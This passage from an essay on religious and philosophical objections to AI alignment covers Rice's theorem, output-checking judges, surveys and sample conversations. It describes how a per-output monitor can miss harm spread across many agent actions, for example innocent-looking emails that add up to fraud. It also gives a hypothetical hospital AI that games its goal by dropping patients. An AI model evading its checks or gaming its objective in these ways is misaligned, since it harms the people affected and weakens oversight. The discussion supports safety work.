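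Carlsmith discusses Lewis's argument in a series of essays on control in the age of AGI. He sees an uncomfortable likeness between the conditioners and people who work on alignment, many of whom assume that values are natural phenomena that engineers can shape, and doubt that objective morality exists. If their work succeeds, a few people may have a lasting influence on future values. Carlsmith suspects that Lewis would object less to engineers who believed in an objective morality, because they could see themselves as helping an AI system to recognise it.

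But Carlsmith thinks Lewis uses the word "tyranny" too broadly. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will care only about paper clips, or Bob, who will love joy and beauty. If you choose Bob, you have not enslaved him, because he acts on his own motives. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain until she loved joy would be quite different. Carlsmith also points out that even if the lack of an objective morality would have terrible consequences, that is not evidence that one exists. Someone who thinks values are part of nature can still care about other people's freedom and refuse to brainwash them.

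He grants Lewis that people who deny objective morality have trouble explaining how moral persuasion differs from conditioning. He also grants that training an AI model is less like creating Bob than it sounds, because developers adjust the same network repeatedly. If at some stage the network came to have wishes of its own, and its experiences mattered, further training might be more like rewiring Alice.

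If machines have no souls or experiences, as believers say, then nobody can wrong them in this way. But Lewis's worry about people remains, because a few companies would still decide how a machine answers when millions of children ask it what is right.

### Rice's theorem and the universal checker

The reply that brains are physical removes one objection to alignment. If a physical brain produces the human conscience, then being made of matter can't be what stops a machine from having one. But a physical brain doesn't guarantee good behavior, as Eichmann's case shows, and physicalism doesn't explain how to build a machine with a conscience, or how to make a machine without one behave well.

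Alignment also has mathematical limits, which hold whether or not people have souls. In the early 1950s the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, such as never printing a false sum. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof uses Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. It applies this result to a hypothetical checker that could determine whether any given program would ever open the floodgates of a dam.

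1. Pick any program, P. We want to know whether P ever stops.
2. Write a new program, Q, which runs P in a harmless simulation and opens the floodgates if P stops.
3. Q will open the floodgates if P stops, and otherwise it never will.
4. So if we run the checker on Q, we learn whether P stops.
5. We could do this for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such checker.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that someone has already written a "judge", a function that classifies any given output as acceptable or not. Even then, no program can determine, for every AI system, whether the judge would accept all of its outputs.

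The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers can still prove some programs safe. For example, an engineer can read a program that only displays the time and see that it will never open the floodgates. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify a finished system of unknown design.

They also describe a simple way to make a system safe by construction. The judge checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless default answer instead. A medical chatbot, for example, might tell the user to ask a doctor. As long as the system always finishes its calculations, the judge will accept everything it says. Writing the judge is difficult, because it brings back the problem of values that nobody can write down. If the judge is too strict, the chatbot will only ever tell users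 to ask a doctor.

The guarantee can also fail when developers run a model in a loop as an agent. The loop may never end, and a judge that looks at one output at a time may miss their combined effect. For example, a hundred emails could carry out a fraud even if each one were innocent on its own. Melo and colleagues propose forcing such systems to halt after a limited number of steps, which would make their behaviour checkable in principle.

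Some people reply that Rice's theorem is irrelevant because real computers have limited memory. If a model always halts, one could in principle test it on every possible input. But even a 100-character message, at eight bits per character, has 2⁸⁰⁰ (about 7 × 10²⁴⁰) possible forms, too many for any computer to try.

### Is perfect alignment impossible?

In May 2026 IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported a claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. It came from Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, who had given the reasoning in words in an earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025):

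1. An AGI must be computationally universal, meaning that it could carry out any computation that a program can.
2. The results of Gödel and Turing imply that nobody can fully predict what a universal system will do.
3. Any further system that people build to control it will have limits of the same kind.
4. So nobody can guarantee that an AGI will stay aligned.

Their further claim that misalignment is inevitable does not follow, because a system that could run a harmful program will not necessarily run it. A laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory, and its calculator program still adds correctly. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes the result more carefully as ruling out "perfect guaranteed alignment".

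People seldom have that kind of guarantee about anything. Parents cannot prove that a new babysitter will never harm their child, so they check her references and go out for an hour before they go away for a weekend. The missing guarantee matters more for a very powerful AI system, because one failure might be impossible to undo. Developers would want much stronger evidence than a few references, but even without a guarantee, their evidence could be better or worse.

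Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that people accept misalignment and manage it by keeping many AI systems with different goals that check one another. To explore this, they had language models debate ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 of their comments. In the debates between companies' closed models, a human expert tried to provoke the models. In the debates between open models, which anyone can download, two of the models had instructions to be contrary. The closed models rarely changed their opinions, while the open ones changed theirs often and expressed a wider range of views. The debates show that some models are easier to sway than others, but they do not test whether a mixture of AI systems would protect anyone from a dangerous one.

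The 2025 version also argues that if the systems' goals are independent, the chance of every system turning harmful at once shrinks exponentially as their number grows. If ten independent systems each have a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. One could be enough if the others failed to stop it in time. Models trained on much the same text may also share faults, so their failures would not be independent.

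Großmann thinks even perfectly aligned systems could do harm together, because people and machines react to one another in unplanned ways. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were responding to one another's sales. Most of those programs were probably doing what their owners had set them to do.

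## Who holds these views and how to answer them

Pew Research Center's *Spirituality Among Americans* reports that 83 per cent of US adults think people have a soul or spirit as well as a physical body. The survey sampled 11,201 people (Church Times, 2024) and ran from 31 July to 6 August 2023 (Aleteia, *Americans are surprisingly spiritual, new study finds*, 2023). In another survey, Pew asked whether people have a soul or spirit as well as a body, according to Religion Unplugged's *The Afterlife Isn’t Going Away*.

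Even among people with no religion, 67 per cent hold the belief, compared with 93 per cent of Protestants. Adults under 30 are less likely to hold it (74 per cent) than those aged 50 or over (88 per cent).

These figures are weak evidence of what people think about AI, because Pew did not ask what the soul does. One person might say yes because she thinks her soul does her reasoning, and another because he hopes to see his late wife again. Pew also did not ask whether computers can have "spirits or spiritual energies", but 57 per cent of adults said animals can, and 26 per cent said the same of objects such as crystals and stones. Many Americans therefore disagree with the theological objection's premise that only human beings have spirit.

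### Philosophers and AI researchers

Philosophers are more divided. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, fewer than a quarter of those they invited. Some of the questions went to only part of the group. These figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and include people who only lean towards an answer:

| Question | Answers | Number who answered |
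|---|---|---|
| Is physicalism about the mind true? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 1,733 |
| Does the Chinese room understand? | Yes 18%, no 67% | 1,031 |
| Are any current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3%, no 82% | 1,092 |
| Will any future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% | 1,092 |
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | Yes 27%, no 54% | 1,016 |

Only 19 per cent of the philosophers leaned towards belief in God, so at least 13 per cent of all those surveyed reject physicalism for non-religious reasons. If the people who answered the Chinese room question are typical of the rest, at least 19 per cent of philosophers are physicalists who agree with Searle. None of the questions in the table was about capability, so a philosopher could give the sceptical answer every time and still expect machines to outdo people at every job. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the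 philosophers may have changed their minds about AI since.

In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median answer for existence by 2034 was 25 per cent among researchers and 30 per cent among the public. By 2100 it was 70 per cent among researchers and 60 per cent among the public. The median chance that such systems would never exist was 25 per cent among the public and 10 per cent among researchers.

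Surveys of AI researchers are easy to misread as showing that many think AGI is impossible. Tech Brew (2025) reports an international survey in which 51 per cent said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI. The other 49 per cent need not think AGI impossible, since someone who expects it but can imagine a war or a ban preventing it would also reject "inevitably". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce AGI. That is a judgement about one method, and a researcher could make it while working on another.

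Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. PhD students were the largest group. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains the first 11 conversations, each 40 minutes to an hour long.

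Across all 97 interviews, 75 per cent of the researchers said at some point that advanced AI, roughly meaning AGI, would arrive eventually, and 22 per cent said only that it never would. The doubters' most common reason was that they could not see current progress leading to it, which is a view about engineering and does not depend on any claim about what makes humans special.

Gates also asked the researchers about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Just over half called it valid at some point. The common objections were again practical. Some said developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it. Others said humans have alignment problems too.

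### Believers who worry about AI and believers who don't

Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical on 25 May 2026. He said that AI companies work under commercial and other pressures, and that "we need moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. At the same event, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, stressed that AI cannot replicate the human capacity to suffer, grow and love. The pope said that AI "needs to be disarmed".

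Nobody on the platform seems to have thought that human uniqueness was a reason to worry less about AI. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that Leo defends adopting AI more slowly, at least at times. However, his main concerns are weapons, work and the power of a few companies, which are different from the concern that a machine could escape its makers' control.

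Other religious leaders have raised that worry directly. In May 2025 two American evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting AI tools that cure diseases but opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Later that year Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

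In *Top 10 Reasons Not To Fear AI*, the statistician Briggs starts from similar beliefs about the mind and concludes that AI is nothing to fear. He holds that some human thought is not material and that a collection of switches will never become a mind. He thinks computer models can do harm only when bad people use them for evil. He also argues that speed cannot bring a computer to life, because one that ticks once a day goes through the same states as one that ticks billions of times a second. He may be right about that, but speed greatly affects what a machine can do, as with an autopilot, which would crash the plane if it ticked only once a day.

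A third position combines the two. In a 2025 blog post, a computer scientist described memory, the senses, reasoning and learning as largely computational, but attributed self-awareness, free will and desire to a "soul", for want of a better name. The writer could imagine a computer doing the equivalent of a baby's crying, but not needing to be held. On this view, a machine might reason very well and want nothing, which leaves open whether it would be safe. You therefore can't infer what someone thinks about the risks of AI from their belief in a soul.

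### What to ask first

It saves time to find out what a person is claiming before answering it. Four questions usually do this, and they work best in this order:

1. Do you think that alignment is unnecessary, or that it is impossible?
2. What do humans have that machines can't have?
3. What would a machine without it be unable to do?
4. Which of your premises would this piece of evidence count against?

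The third question is the most useful because the answer shows whether the two people disagree about what machines can do. If the answer is "nothing you could observe", they expect the same behaviour from machines and can leave the soul or consciousness alone. If the answer is "it could never run a business", they disagree about capability and can look at what machines do.

The fourth question, for the person replying, is whether their evidence addresses the claim. Molaison's operation is evidence about how human memory works, and Deep Blue's victory is evidence about what a machine can do at chess, but neither is a reply to someone who claims only that chatbots feel nothing.

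### A believer in the soul

Ruth, a retired teacher, tells her nephew that computers have no souls and that alignment research is a waste of money. He asks her what a computer can't do without a soul, because denying that anyone has one would only start a long argument. She says that it can't love anybody or tell right from wrong. He accepts this for the sake of argument and asks whether a computer could manage a hospital's waiting list.

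She thinks it could. Suppose, he says, that the hospital tells the system to shorten the list, and it removes every patient who misses a phone call. Ruth says the managers are to blame. Perhaps they are, but they meant no harm, so watching out for bad people would not have protected the patients. Somebody has to do the work of alignment, which is getting the system to do what the hospital meant.

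Ruth may answer that this proves her point, since a clerk with a conscience would have known better. That is a sensible reply, but she began by calling alignment unnecessary and now thinks it is needed and very difficult. Her nephew can point this out without arguing against the soul.

She may still say that nothing without a conscience should decide who gets treated, however well it does in tests, and that hospitals should leave such decisions to people. Many who work on alignment would agree with her. Or she may believe that large-scale planning requires a soul, so machines will never do much more than manage waiting lists. Nobody can refute that today, but it is a prediction, so her nephew can fairly ask what a machine would have to do to change her mind.

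### Someone waiting for AI to wake up

Daniel, who is not religious, says he will start worrying about AI when it becomes conscious. His friend Amina, a doctor, replies that the measles virus harms people without being conscious.

Daniel is right that a virus makes no plans, so Amina asks whether making plans requires experience. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, thinks that people who link AI consciousness to existential risk are confusing consciousness with intelligence, and that only intelligence directly indicates how dangerous a system could be. Participants in a workshop at ZiF, the centre for interdisciplinary research at Bielefeld University, agreed that consciousness makes little difference to the risk, though they took the risk seriously enough to advise against making AI models massively larger. Daniel doesn't have to defer to these experts, but he does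 need a reason why a plan would fail merely because nobody felt anything while making it.

He has one possible reason, which is that consciousness could turn out to be necessary for some abilities, so unconscious machines would get stuck at some level. VanRullen allows for this, but also allows that consciousness might help with alignment, which would make unconscious machines more dangerous than conscious ones. There is no agreed test for experience, so Amina can't rule out either possibility.

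But this does not justify Daniel's plan to wait. Suppose he is right that no unconscious machine could run a company, and one day a machine runs one well. He will conclude that it has become conscious, but only after it already has the abilities that worried Amina. If he wants a warning before then, he has to watch what machines can do, as she does.

The same confusion can frighten people for no good reason, because a chatbot that says it is conscious is no more dangerous than it was before it said so.

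### A materialist sceptic

Priya, a software engineer, doesn't believe in souls. She has read Landgrebe and Smith and thinks nobody will ever have a good enough model of a living mind to build an AGI. Her colleague Tom tells her that the brain is physical, so a computer could simulate it. This is a bad reply because she already agrees that the brain is physical, and that alone doesn't show that a computer could simulate it.

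Tom does better when he turns to machines that fall short of AGI and asks whether she thinks software controlling a power grid can be left to itself. She says of course not. She tests such systems for a living but calls the work safety engineering, so part of their disagreement was about terminology.

The remaining question is how much anyone should spend on preparing for AGI. Tom asks how sure she is that it will never arrive. If she says 95 per cent, he can point out that people insure their houses although the chance of a fire in any year is well under 1 per cent. She can reply that a small chance of something terrible can be used to justify spending on almost anything, and that the same money could fix faults engineers already know about. Tom would then have to make a separate and difficult argument that research done now would help whoever builds an AGI later.

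Priya can reasonably hold out here, since nobody has built an AGI or shown that a program could do everything a brain does. She can add that most AI researchers doubt that larger versions of today's systems will get there. She may also agree with van Rooij, quoted by ScienceBlog, that people overestimate computers and vastly underestimate human cognition. But she can't fairly treat the lack of proof that AGI is possible as proof that it is impossible. If she and Tom want to take it further, each could write down a result that would surprise them, with a date, and compare notes when the date comes.

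### Replies that do more harm than good

Ruth's nephew was wise not to tell her that science has disproved the soul, because it hasn't. The evidence from surgery and brain injury counts heavily against some ideas of the soul but barely counts against others. Telling believers otherwise is also a poor tactic, because it pressures them to give up something precious before they can discuss power grids, when they could keep their belief and still support alignment research.

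Benchmark scores are useful against someone who says machines can't do a certain task, if the test is sound and the machine hasn't seen the answers. They don't answer Searle, whose imaginary room gives perfect answers from the start. Relying on them alone is also risky, because someone persuaded by one high score has been given no reason to keep her new view when a harder test comes out and scores drop to nearly zero.

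Appealing to the experts is tempting too, but philosophers are too divided about physicalism for that to settle much.

### Whether such arguments change minds

No published experiment seems to have tested which arguments about AI risk persuade religious people or people who think human minds are unique. The advice above rests on logic and ordinary experience of arguments, so it could be wrong about what works.

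Gates's interviews are the nearest thing to evidence. Thirty of the 97 researchers said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive. Nine of those 30 also estimated when it would arrive, and four of the nine put it more than 200 years away. In the four cases that anyone checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that talking about it had shifted them a little. Five or six months afterwards, 51 per cent of those followed up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

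These numbers probably make the results look better than they were, because there was no comparison group and people may tell a friendly interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear. The researchers were also very different from Ruth, since they worked on AI and few of the doubters' reasons had to do with souls.

Gates came to think that changing minds takes more individual care than young campaigners expect, especially with older people who have settled views. The relationship between speaker and listener seemed to matter separately from the quality of the arguments, and it probably helped if the listener saw the speaker as a member of their own group. If that holds outside AI research, a congregation might listen more readily to a priest who worries about AI than to a programmer who does.

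Researchers could check this fairly cheaply with an experiment. They could give one group of believers the argument that brains are physical, and a second group an argument that starts from the premise that humans have souls and focuses on what a machine could do without one. A third group would read something unrelated. They would then ask all three groups how much they support alignment research, and ask again six months later.
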